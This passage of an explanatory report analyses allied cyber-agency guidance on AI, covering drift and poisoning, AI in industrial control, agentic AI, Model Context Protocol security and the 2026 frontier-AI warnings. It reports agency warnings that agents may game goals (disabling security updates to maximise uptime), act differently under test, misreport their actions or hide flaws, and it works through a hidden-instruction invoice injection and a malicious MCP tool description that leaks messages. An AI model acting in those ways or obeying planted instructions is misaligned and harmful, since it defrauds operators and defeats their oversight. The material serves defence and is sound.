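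As a rule of thumb, the agencies say slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. But one of their own examples of drift, a data source switching from miles to kilometres, is abrupt, since a distance recorded as 100 becomes 161 at once. Davis Wright Tremaine also describes drift as "gradual or sudden", and adds that attackers can exploit it to get past AI safeguards.

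Attacks can also be gradual. In the NSA staff's hypothetical firewall example, the hackers make their traffic slightly more unusual with each round of training. A backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

Looking for the cause is safer. The insurer can ask honest garages what they now charge, check whether the change comes from one data supplier, and look in the provenance record for a signed format change. This takes more work than watching an error rate, but it distinguishes inflation from fraud.

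The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing new data with the training data, and retraining regularly on recent data. They want closer monitoring where mistakes are dangerous, as in healthcare. But retraining also gives attackers another chance to manipulate the model. If an insurer retrains every month, a fraud ring can raise its false bills by 1% a month so that they look like everyone else's. The agencies say new data need the same checks as the original data, and this rule therefore matters most for systems that learn continuously.

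### Data quality as a security matter

The agencies discuss missing metadata, unrepresentative samples and accidental duplicates in their chapter on "maliciously modified data", although these faults usually involve no malice. Metadata is missing, for example, when a column of payments doesn't specify the currency. If the same claim is duplicated 50 times by mistake, the model gives it far too much weight. The agencies treat AI here as an unreliable component, and much of the remedy consists of ordinary statistical methods.

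There are good reasons to include such faults. Integrity is one of the classic aims of computer security, and a customer whose honest claim the model rejects suffers the same loss whether a hacker or a typing error caused the rejection. The same records and monitoring can help find both. An organisation that ignores everyday errors will also struggle to notice an attack, because it does not know what normal data look like.

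But security measures cannot repair most of these faults. A signature can show that a dataset has not been altered, and encryption can keep it confidential, but neither makes the data accurate or representative. If an organisation makes its head of cybersecurity accountable for AI, as the April 2024 guidance recommends, that person is now also responsible for sampling and duplicates, although a statistician or an experienced claims clerk is more likely to notice that the training data contain hardly any motorcycles.

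Security staff also tend to restrict access to data, which makes sense when the data are confidential. But outsiders find many of the errors in public datasets. Carlini's team could measure the problem of expired domains because the lists of addresses were open to everyone. Hiding the lists would make the attack harder, but it would also keep outsiders from checking them for errors.

The guidance is more political on bias. The agencies cite President Trump's Executive Order 14179, which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and then define a biased system as one that is systematically inaccurate. This definition covers a model trained on too few examples of motorcycles, but not one trained on the records of an insurer that rejected honest claims more often when they came from poor districts. That model could predict the insurer's past decisions very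 accurately and still be unfair. The agencies' advice to correct inaccuracies would not help the rejected customers, because the records correctly show what the insurer did.

A broad definition also makes it harder to know how often attacks happen. If an insurer reports every drop in accuracy as a security incident, it counts drops caused by rising repair prices together with those caused by a fraud ring. The insurer can use one system to monitor both, but it should record whether each drop was caused by an error, drift or a suspected attack.

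## AI in industrial control systems, December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on adding AI to operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and trains. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it in collaboration with the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, both from outside the Five Eyes, were also authors.

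The contributors to the guidance were the oil company BP, some unnamed Australian infrastructure operators and five companies that sell network or security products: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. None of the big developers of language models is listed, although the agencies ask a good deal of AI suppliers.

### Why control systems differ from office computers

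An insurer can pay claims a day late if its AI model fails, but a water treatment plant has to keep running. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, an earlier allied document from ASD's ACSC that the NSA and CISA also signed, says that people who run OT must consider threats to life in their daily decisions. The hazards include high voltages, explosions, speeding trains and water treatment chemicals.

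Even a routine backup, harmless in most offices, may delay urgent safety messages in a plant if both use the same crowded network. After a ransomware attack on a safety system, paying the ransom is often not an option because nobody can quickly check whether the attackers changed anything besides encrypting the files.

Industrial equipment stays in service for a long time, so technical details, such as which address in a controller operates which circuit breaker, are unlikely to change within five years and may stay the same for 20 or more. Stolen details remain useful to an attacker for just as long. Many older machines also lack the computing power and standard data formats that AI needs.

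Office security often puts confidentiality first. In operational technology (OT), availability typically has the highest priority, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), course notes on NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). For example, a town can cope with a stranger learning its water pressure, but not with losing its water supply. The Australian centre puts safety above everything else, so operators may have to shut down a plant that is still running.

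In the December principles, "safety" means only protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm by the machinery. "Security" has its usual meaning of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The agencies leave out fairness, bias and the misuse of AI to produce harmful content.

### Where AI fits in a plant

The agencies describe a plant using the Purdue model, a standard scheme that sorts equipment into levels, from the machines up to the company's offices. The table shows the model applied to a waterworks.

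| Level | Equipment | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Provide data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for individual machines | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or keep a machine in a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens for one process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
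| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for business processes and data analysis |

Predictive models are most common at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. This split reflects common practice and is not a rule. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, concludes in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* that the agencies treat AI as an adviser and not a controller. Most of their advice fits that description, but at level 1 they accept small models that run inside the controllers and help keep equipment safe.

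### The four principles

**Understand AI.** The agencies list ten risks, and only one is mainly about attackers. The others include poor data, model drift, false alarms that distract operators, and decisions that nobody can explain. Because language models can hallucinate, the agencies say AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

This is the clearest limit in the document, but the agencies do not say when an exception would be acceptable, or whether a model makes a safety decision if it only summarises alarms for the person who decides. Their concern about false information reaching operators suggests caution about such summaries too.

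They also warn that people who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant without it. Operators should learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

Under the guidance, owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. The NSA (2025) was stricter in its announcement, advising them to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

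The agencies want owners to make several demands on vendors, some of which now build AI into industrial devices:

- The contract should explain in detail what the AI features do.
- The vendor should supply a list of software components and say where the models come from and where they run.
- It should tell customers if it discovers that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action, in addition to reporting ordinary security flaws.
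- A data policy should settle where the plant's data go and whether the vendor may train on them.
- The operator should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

The duty to report bad advice is especially useful because, without it, an operator may never learn that the same model failed at another plant. But the agencies do not say what a small water utility should do if every vendor refuses.

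**Establish governance and testing.** Senior managers, plant engineers, security staff and AI specialists should share oversight of AI, with clear roles for each. Testing should begin on separate equipment and become more realistic before the system enters the working plant. The agencies concede that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. Owners should therefore set a minimum performance level below which the plant returns to non-AI methods, but the agencies suggest no figures.

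The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise owners to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but do not call for a ban. Where AI does change a machine's control instructions, owners should require a person to intervene at certain points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The agencies acknowledge that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A person with two seconds to object provides little protection, so the AI also needs fixed limits that it cannot override.

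### A model that predicts pump failures

The agencies give a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Collecting the data must not push network use above 80%, to leave room for urgent messages.

The only risk the agencies name in this example is that the company might replace equipment too early. They do not mention that the model might miss a failure, which could be far more dangerous.

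A water works with 100 pumps could also follow the agencies' recommendation to push data out of the plant, so that the AI system never needs access to the control network. Every hour, a computer inside the plant would summarise each pump's vibration, motor temperature and power use, and send the summaries through a one-way link to the office network, where the model runs. A hacker who took over the model could not use this link to reach the pumps.

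The water works keeps its network diagrams and controller settings in-house, because the model does not need them and they would be valuable to an attacker. The hourly readings are less sensitive, but they can still reveal how the plant works. If a vendor trains a model on the readings, traces may remain in the model long after the water works has deleted the originals.

Suppose the model predicts that pump 12 will probably fail within 30 days. It can only recommend a repair. An engineer measures the vibration with a handheld meter and listens to the bearings. If she agrees, the maintenance manager approves the job, and an operator starts a standby pump before anyone opens pump 12. The waterworks logs the model's inputs and its recommendation so that staff can later find out why it was right or wrong.

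Many of the model's warnings will be false even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose that two of the 100 pumps fail in an average month, and that the model catches 90% of failures but flags 5% of healthy pumps each month. Over a year it gives about 22 correct warnings and 59 false ones, and misses two failures. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings are false because healthy pumps are much more common than failing ones. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

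False warnings waste time and money, and they may lead engineers to ignore the model. A stricter setting that flagged only 1% of healthy pumps would reduce false warnings to about 12 a year but would probably miss more failures.

If the model misses a failure, a conventional pressure switch should start the standby pump, as it did before the waterworks had AI. This works only if the company maintains the switch and the pump. Cutting routine inspections because the model seems reliable saves money but weakens the protection against the model's mistakes.

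### Harm without an attacker

A failed pump may only interrupt the supply, but wrong advice about chemicals can make people ill. Kelley imagines a generative model that misreads unusual sensor data at a water treatment plant and makes a recommendation that changes the chemical dose. For example, a dirty sensor could report too little chlorine, leading the model to recommend a higher dose. If a tired operator accepted it, households would receive water with too much chlorine, even though no one had stolen a password or broken through a firewall.

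A one-way link does not prevent this accident, because the operator still acts on the bad advice inside the plant. Testing a water sample by hand would prevent it. The same test would reveal a sensor reading falsified by a hacker, so the plant needs the check whether or not anyone expects an attack.

The agencies define safety and security separately but address them together. They recommend safe operating limits that can reveal drift, harmful changes to a model or a security problem. They also want emergency plans to cover both attacks on an AI system and unintentional failures. When the allies published advice on industrial networks in January 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British cyber centre, described cyber security more generally as a foundation for physical safety and uninterrupted service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New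 Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*.

The cause of a faulty reading still matters after the immediate danger is over. A technician can clean a dirty sensor, but if a hacker changed the reading, other safety equipment may be unreliable too. The Australian centre asks whether an organisation would be prepared to send staff to a site in that situation.

In these principles, the agencies treat AI mostly as an unreliable component of something more valuable, such as a water supply or a power grid. They also treat it as a possible way in for attackers, but say little about attackers who use AI themselves. Infrastructure owners and operators, the intended readers, have a strong motive to follow the advice because accidents happen on their own sites. But like other buyers of AI, they depend on vendors for repairs, so the demands on vendors matter a great deal.

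### Objections from engineers and security specialists

Most of the published reactions were favourable, but several specialists doubted that plants were ready for the advice. Sam Maesschalck, an OT engineer at the training company Immersive Labs, thought the agencies had asked the right questions. But he argued in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* that adding AI would fail unless plants first dealt with older problems. Some devices cannot supply enough data, and some plants have no complete list of their equipment, so it is hard to predict how a new system will affect the rest. The agencies recommend keeping an inventory of AI components, but the inventory will be of little use to a plant that does not know what its AI is connected to.

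Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that the pace of change was the greater difficulty, because plants change their equipment slowly, often for good reason, while vendors and internal teams rush to install AI. He welcomed the attention to drift but warned against treating the principles as a checklist.

Falling back on manual control may also be harder than the agencies suggest. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that wants resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

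The agencies also allow a return to conventional automation, so the survey result does not mean that 85% of plants would stop if their AI failed. A waterworks that loses its pump forecasts, for example, can go back to scheduled inspections. The danger is greater where AI has replaced the older controls, or where the people who knew how to run the plant by hand have retired.

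## Guidance on AI agents, 2026

The December 2025 principles mostly deal with AI that advises a person, who then acts. Five months later, the allies published a separate document on agents, which act by themselves, called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Six agencies wrote it: CISA, the NSA, and the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres. The FBI, which had signed the three previous AI documents, is not an author.

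The NSA posted the guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Australia led the work. The text is under Australian government copyright, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* that it "joined" the Australians. The NSA used the same verb in its press release, which appears in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*.

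The agencies describe an agentic system as a language model combined with tools, outside data, a memory and a planning process. A person sets the goal, and the agent works out the steps. Some agents can also create "sub-agents" to do parts of the job. Unlike a script that restarts a server every night, an agent told to minimise the server's downtime has to choose how to do it, and it may choose a method the owner doesn't want.

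The agencies' main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Organisations should also consider other solutions, including dropping a low-value process. This limit is hard to reconcile with the opening of the guidance, where the agencies note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and with their later advice on "high stakes actions". The agencies probably expect some organisations to exceed the limit and want them to do so as safely as possible.

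### The five risk classes

**Privilege.** Organisations often grant an agent too much access at the start and never review it. The agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If several agents log in with the same permanent key, a thief who copies it can act as any of them, and monitoring software may detect only normal activity by a trusted agent.

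**Design and configuration.** In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The system checks permissions only at start-up and stores the result. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component, and the agent uses the stored approval to open account functions that should require a new check. The agent is not isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them.

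**Behaviour.** Agents may pursue a goal in ways their owners did not intend. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates, because updates require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the wording of the goal but defeats its purpose. They also warn that agents may behave differently during tests, misreport what they have done, or conceal flaws they discover. They cite no experiments for these claims. In earlier guidance they were concerned with inaccuracy and drift, but here they also treat the agent itself as a possible source of danger.

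The longer example of behaviour risk is more ordinary. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not authorised to give such orders. It has no strange goal and deceives nobody. The example would fit equally well under privilege, because the company let the agent delete logs, which it did not need to do to install patches.

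**Structure.** Agents that depend on one another can fail together. The agencies give a hypothetical example in which a small coordination fault makes several agents replan and pass vague tasks back and forth until they overload the computers. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose output contains instructions that spread to a second agent and expose confidential documents. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, so an attacker can trick them by publishing a tool with a persuasive description or a name similar to a legitimate tool's.

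Attackers can also overload a system on purpose. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, a later allied document on the cost of running AI describes "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone feeds a system complex queries or loops to exhaust its owner's budget.

**Accountability** is hard to establish when several agents share a task. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the invoice and a third sends the money to the wrong company, an investigator has to trace several small decisions through long logs kept in different places. Repeating the task may not reveal the fault, because agents may act differently the second time even when the request looks identical.

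### How a poisoned invoice becomes a payment

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent that has access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool used by the agent inherits the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. A similar attack can work through a single email.

Suppose the maker of hydraulic parts buys an AI agent to handle purchasing. The company has 300 suppliers and receives 1,200 invoices a month. The agent's job is to read invoices, match them with orders and prepare payments. During the trial, staff also let it edit supplier records and release payments of up to $50,000, because approving everything by hand was slow. Nobody withdrew these rights afterwards.

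1. An attacker emails an invoice that appears to come from a real supplier of seals. Hidden text in the file states that the supplier has a new bank account and tells the agent to update the record.
2. The agent reads the invoice and treats the hidden instruction as part of its task.
3. It changes the account number in the supplier's record.
4. Two days later, the real supplier sends a real invoice for $38,000. The agent matches it with a real order and pays the attacker's account.
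5. The log shows an authorised agent paying an authorised supplier for goods that arrived. The company discovers the theft five weeks later, when the supplier asks for its money.

Several of the agencies' recommendations apply to this attack, but they would not have worked equally well.

| Recommendation | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Filter inputs for malicious instructions | Might catch the hidden text, but the attacker can reword it |
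| Limit access to what the task requires | Prevents step 3, because the agent cannot edit supplier records |
| Separate the agent that reads from the one that acts | Helps only if the reading agent cannot pass on new bank details |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Prevents step 3 if the approver phones the supplier on a known number |
| Log what the agent retrieved before it acted | Does not stop the payment, but shows which email led to it |

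Limiting access is the most reliable of these measures, as it is against other prompt injections, but a hidden instruction could still cause the agent to prepare a payment for goods that never arrived. The company therefore also needs to check payments against delivery records and set a daily spending limit, using conventional software that the agent cannot change.

### The advice by stage

The agencies give their advice in four stages, with 108 recommendations in all.

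| Stage | Main readers | Recommendations | Central advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 | Give every agent its own identity; let people interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | 34 | Test in isolation, allow only approved tools, make it possible to return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | 23 | Start with little access, widen it in steps, make the agent stop and ask when uncertain |
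| Operation | Vendors and operators | 37 | Monitor constantly, keep access minimal, require approval for high-impact actions |

"Graduated autonomy" means giving an agent more freedom over time if it performs well and reducing that freedom after failures. The purchasing agent might only draft payments for its first three months. If it made few mistakes, the company could let it release payments under $500 to accounts already on file.

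The agencies do not specify how good an agent's record has to be before it gets more access. After three months the agent may have handled 3,600 honest invoices correctly, which is decent evidence that it can read invoices but hardly evidence that it resists hidden instructions, since perhaps nobody sent any. The company would have to attack its own agent to find out, and the agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A cautious company might therefore never find good grounds for giving its agent more access.

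Some of the recommended safeguards use agents to supervise other agents. A second agent can check new tasks against company policy, and redundant agents can check each other's results. These checks may catch random mistakes, but if both agents run on the same model, text that misleads one may also mislead the other.

Until standards and tests improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Many companies buy agents for efficiency, so they will find this advice the hardest to follow.

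### Putting 108 recommendations in order

The total rises to 140 with the section on future research and an appendix of basic precautions to take before installing an agent. The agencies do not rank the items, and several repeat each other. The advice to limit an agent's access, for example, appears under design, under operation and in the appendix. Others are hard to find. The rule that high-stakes actions need both human approval and agreement between agents appears under the management of third-party components, where a finance manager would be unlikely to look.

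A company that only buys an agent can start with the 60 recommendations for deployment and operation. That is still too many to introduce at once, and some depend on the vendor, such as making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code.

The allies did set priorities in their October 2026 guidance on AI costs, which Canada published. They sorted uses of AI into three tiers, with cyber defence at the top and routine tasks such as drafting emails at the bottom, according to ExecutiveGov. This was easier, because ranking business tasks by importance does not require knowing which defences work best.

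The agents guidance does give a basis for ranking. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, the hydraulics company should first decide whether it needs an agent at all, then remove all access the task does not require. Next it should require approval for actions it cannot undo, and store logs where the agent cannot alter them. Input filters, trust scores and software that monitors for unusual behaviour can come later, because they help only if they detect a problem.

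Advice on defending against attackers who use AI agents also supports limiting access first. CISA's main measures against such attackers in November 2026 included least privilege and network segmentation, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). In the same article, Florian Roth of Nextron Systems goes further and wants a justification for every feature, long-lived password and vendor connection.

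A small business faced with 108 unranked items may well start with the easiest ones, which is worse than the problems a ranking can cause. With a ranking, a company might stop after the first few items, even though CISA warned that none of its measures is enough alone. The best order also depends on the system. A company with 40 cooperating agents, for example, may need to separate them before it does almost anything else.

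### What passes through the Model Context Protocol

Limiting an agent's access is harder when the agent can find new tools while running. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for messages between AI applications and other software. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Each application and tool needs to support the format only once, whereas connecting five applications to 20 tools without a shared format could take 100 separate connectors. Anthropic lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

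On 20 May 2026, three weeks after the joint guidance on agents, the NSA (2026) announced that its AI Security Center was releasing an information sheet. The sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), has no allied co-signers.

When an employee asks the purchasing agent for the price of 200 seals, the request travels as follows:

1. The application passes the request to the language model, which decides what information it needs and writes a structured request for a tool.
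2. The client, a piece of software inside the application, turns this into a protocol message and sends it to a server.
3. The server matches the message with a tool, such as a supplier's catalogue, and runs it.
4. The result returns through the client to the model, which either answers the employee or asks for another tool.

Servers also send the model descriptions of their available tools. The descriptions and the tools' results reach the model as text, and either can contain instructions.

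The NSA found that many systems built on the protocol take the good faith of the other parts for granted:

- The protocol does not require a server to know who is connecting, and many implementations have no login at all.
- A user may approve a server once, and the server can later change what it does without asking again.
- A client connected to several servers may share information from one with the others.
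- One agent often accepts another's output without checking it.
- Access often depends on a "bearer token", which works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. The core specification did not require tokens to expire.

These assumptions were more reasonable in the protocol's original setting. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol's designers had in mind a single AI application communicating with a server program on the same machine. A company may now connect its agent to remote servers run by strangers. The NSA compares the protocol to those of the early web, which also spread faster than their security developed.

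### Why patching one component is not enough

The NSA writes that these faults are not "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level". An endpoint is one end of a connection, such as the client or a server. In the NSA's clearest example, researchers connected one client to a legitimate server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

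It is hard to say which component to repair. The WhatsApp server answered a valid request from an authorised client. The client passed a tool description to the model, as it should, and the model acted on it. The only malicious component belongs to the attacker, who will not fix it. The fault comes from how the components work together, so the NSA wants changes throughout the system, from protocol design and agent behaviour to long-term monitoring.

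Some flaws are simpler. A program for testing MCP servers accepted unchecked messages, which let attackers run their own code until its developers released an update. The NSA's argument therefore applies to misplaced trust between components rather than to ordinary programming errors, which still need patches.

Most of the NSA's recommendations are nevertheless for individual organisations. It advises them to choose maintained servers, run tools in sandboxes, check every parameter, sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, filter each tool's output before the next one uses it, and scan their networks for forgotten servers. A company can do all this while it waits for others to change the protocol. The most useful measure for the hydraulics company is to divide its tools into zones of trust. An agent that reads outside catalogues would then have no connection to the finance system,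 and a malicious catalogue could at worst give it false prices.

The two documents of spring 2026 differ on how new the security risks of AI agents are. In the joint guidance, the agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. The NSA, which also signed that guidance, writes in its own sheet that agents bring "novel and systemic risks" that established defences do not adequately address. A January white paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, leaves room for both views. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), the paper covers nearly forty threats and separates familiar ones that AI makes worse, such as missing logins, from those that arise only when a language model uses tools, such as instructions to the model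 placed in a tool's description.

### The July revision of the protocol

A draft of a revised protocol appeared on 21 May, one day after the NSA's sheet, so the sheet can hardly have prompted it. The final version followed on 28 July. Servers no longer have to remember earlier exchanges with a client, because each request carries the information it needs. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, concludes that the new version removes several old risks. There are no protocol sessions for an attacker to hijack, servers can no longer send unsolicited prompts, and login methods are stronger.

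But the application now has to keep a record of the work in progress. If the developer has not protected that record, an attacker who can alter it may reach other customers' data. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports another new risk from the same research, which is that a message's header and body may not match. A security filter that reads only the header could then let through a request it was supposed to block. Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but both mechanisms are plausible.

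Drawing on two years of building agents with the protocol, Kale (2026) writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement to "your endpoints and developers". The NSA had warned in May against relying on repairs made there. The revision fixes some faults in the protocol itself, as the NSA wanted, but leaves more of the remaining work to thousands of developers whose skill varies widely.

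Old versions will also stay in use for a long time. The project allows 12 months before it drops certain older features, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. That figure greatly overstates the number of users, since automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but it suggests that there are many servers to update.

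### Does human approval scale?

The joint guidance requires human approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports research by the security company BeyondTrust, which found that in four weeks coding agents had asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests. Checking every command for ten seconds would take about 3,560 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for 22 people. Just over two people could approve each request once at the same pace, but they would be approving about ten commands at a time without seeing them.

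BeyondTrust sells access-control tools, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, and coding agents probably issue more commands than most other agents. The figures also don't show how carefully people review what they approve. The value of human approval depends on how careful that review is, but no public study from 2026 seems to have measured it.

Approval works much better when people reserve it for a few important actions. If the purchasing agent takes ten actions for each of its 1,200 monthly invoices, reviewing every action for ten seconds would take 33 hours a month, most of it wasted on harmless steps such as opening a file. If each of the 300 suppliers changes banks once in five years, people would have five bank changes to approve each month, plus, say, 60 large payments. Allowing five minutes for each of these 65 decisions, which is enough time to phone a supplier, would take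 less than six hours a month.

The approver also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. If the screen shows only "Supplier has confirmed new bank details", the clerk is reading a summary written by a model that has read the attacker's hidden text. The clerk should see the original email and the old account number, and confirm the change with the supplier directly.

Forrester, an analyst firm, responded to the guidance by promoting its own security framework, AEGIS. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* presents human approval as a mandatory control, whereas the agencies only recommend it. A mandatory control would prevent a busy department from quietly switching approval off, but it cannot ensure that people read what they approve.

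Stopping an agent in an emergency needs a different arrangement. Roth notes in Help Net Security that an alert may arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. He is writing about intruders, but a hijacked purchasing agent could make many payments in that hour. The joint guidance suggests monitoring that can pause an agent automatically. A company could let software stop the agent immediately and require a person to restart it, though an occasional false alarm would delay some invoices.

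John Harmon of the security company Elastic supports a similar division of labour in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. He wants AI to sort alerts and help with the response while people oversee the critical decisions. Harmon, whose company sells such AI tools, calls this model "human in the lead".

### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability for their agents and assign responsibility for errors, but they do not say who should be held responsible. A clerk who had approved the change of bank account would be the easiest person to blame for the stolen $38,000, but that would be unfair if the clerk had 400 requests to approve that day and saw only the agent's summaries. The manager who let the agent edit supplier records had more control over the outcome. Holding that manager responsible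 also gives them a reason to review the agent's access.

Responsibility for an agent's actions is hard to establish without good records. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, logging the tools it uses, the information it retrieves and any changes to its access, and preventing it from altering the logs. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA added advice for developers on incidents that originate with the agent itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

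With such records, the hydraulics company could trace the changed account number to one email and find every other supplier record the agent edited after reading that email. The company could also see who had given the agent permission to edit them. If the agent had shared a login with the finance staff, the log would show only that someone in finance had changed the number.

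## The 2026 warnings about frontier AI

The guidance on agents is for organisations that install AI themselves. Seven weeks after it came out, the heads of the same six agencies warned about attackers using AI. In October 2026, three US agencies followed with advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. The warning and the October advice are mainly about "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, and both describe AI chiefly as a source of danger.

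### The leaders' statement of June 2026

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement of 22 June, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), is three pages long. The heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres signed it, as did CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, and the NSA's David Imbordino. In *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, Muncaster (2026) described such a call to action as rare.

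The agency heads write that frontier models will fundamentally change attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They argue that AI lets less capable people mount attacks and lets attackers exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered. They expect AI to improve defence "over time", which suggests that attackers may benefit first.

The agencies offer no evidence for the timeline. They write that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" but do not say who anticipates this. Unlike the April 2024 guidance, the statement cites no public sources. The agencies may have secret test results or intelligence to support the forecast. But they chose no public measure that could confirm it, such as the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack, so outsiders cannot tell, even months later, whether the forecast was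 right.

Near the end, the agency heads write that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, a weaker claim that is easier to accept. If that is true, a company that reviews its defences every three years should do so more often, even if attacks have not changed fundamentally.

The intended readers are boards and chief executives, while most of the earlier documents were for technical staff and the managers of particular systems. The Australians list the audience on the web page as small and medium businesses, large organisations, infrastructure operators and government (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). The signatories tell boards and chief executives to give their cyber staff authority and resources, and to make sure that defences work in a real incident.

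### Five familiar remedies

The statement has five practical actions:

1. Limit system access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be connected.
2. Install security fixes faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Rehearse plans for containing and recovering from a break-in.

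The agency heads concede that these actions "are not new" but consider them urgent now. A security team could have received the same list ten years earlier, but it can still be good advice because faster attacks may call for carrying out the same measures faster.

Suppose the maker of hydraulic parts installs security fixes once a month, and the fixes come out at random times. Attackers can study a published fix to learn which flaw it repairs, then attack companies that have not installed it. If this study takes 20 days, attackers have an average of 1.7 days to exploit each flaw before the manufacturer installs the fix. If AI shortens the study to two days, the average rises to 13 days. Installing fixes weekly instead of monthly cuts it to 1.8 days.

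The old remedy still works in this example, but the company has to test and install fixes about four times as often. A waterworks that must stop a pump to update its controller may not be able to do that. The agency heads acknowledge that delays are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles. For such systems, the first action, cutting unnecessary connections, probably matters more than the second.

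An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) objected that this is a problem "we cannot patch our way out of". That is true of zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, and the signatories expect new ones as AI develops. However, most of the five actions do not depend on a fix. An attacker using a zero-day flaw still has trouble reaching a controller with no outside connection, and a rehearsed recovery plan helps after any kind of break-in.

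The greater weakness is that many organisations have heard this advice for years without following it. The signatories try to change that by addressing the people who control budgets, but they offer no money and impose no requirements, so a board that has put off replacing an old system because of its cost still has to find the money.

### Using AI for defence

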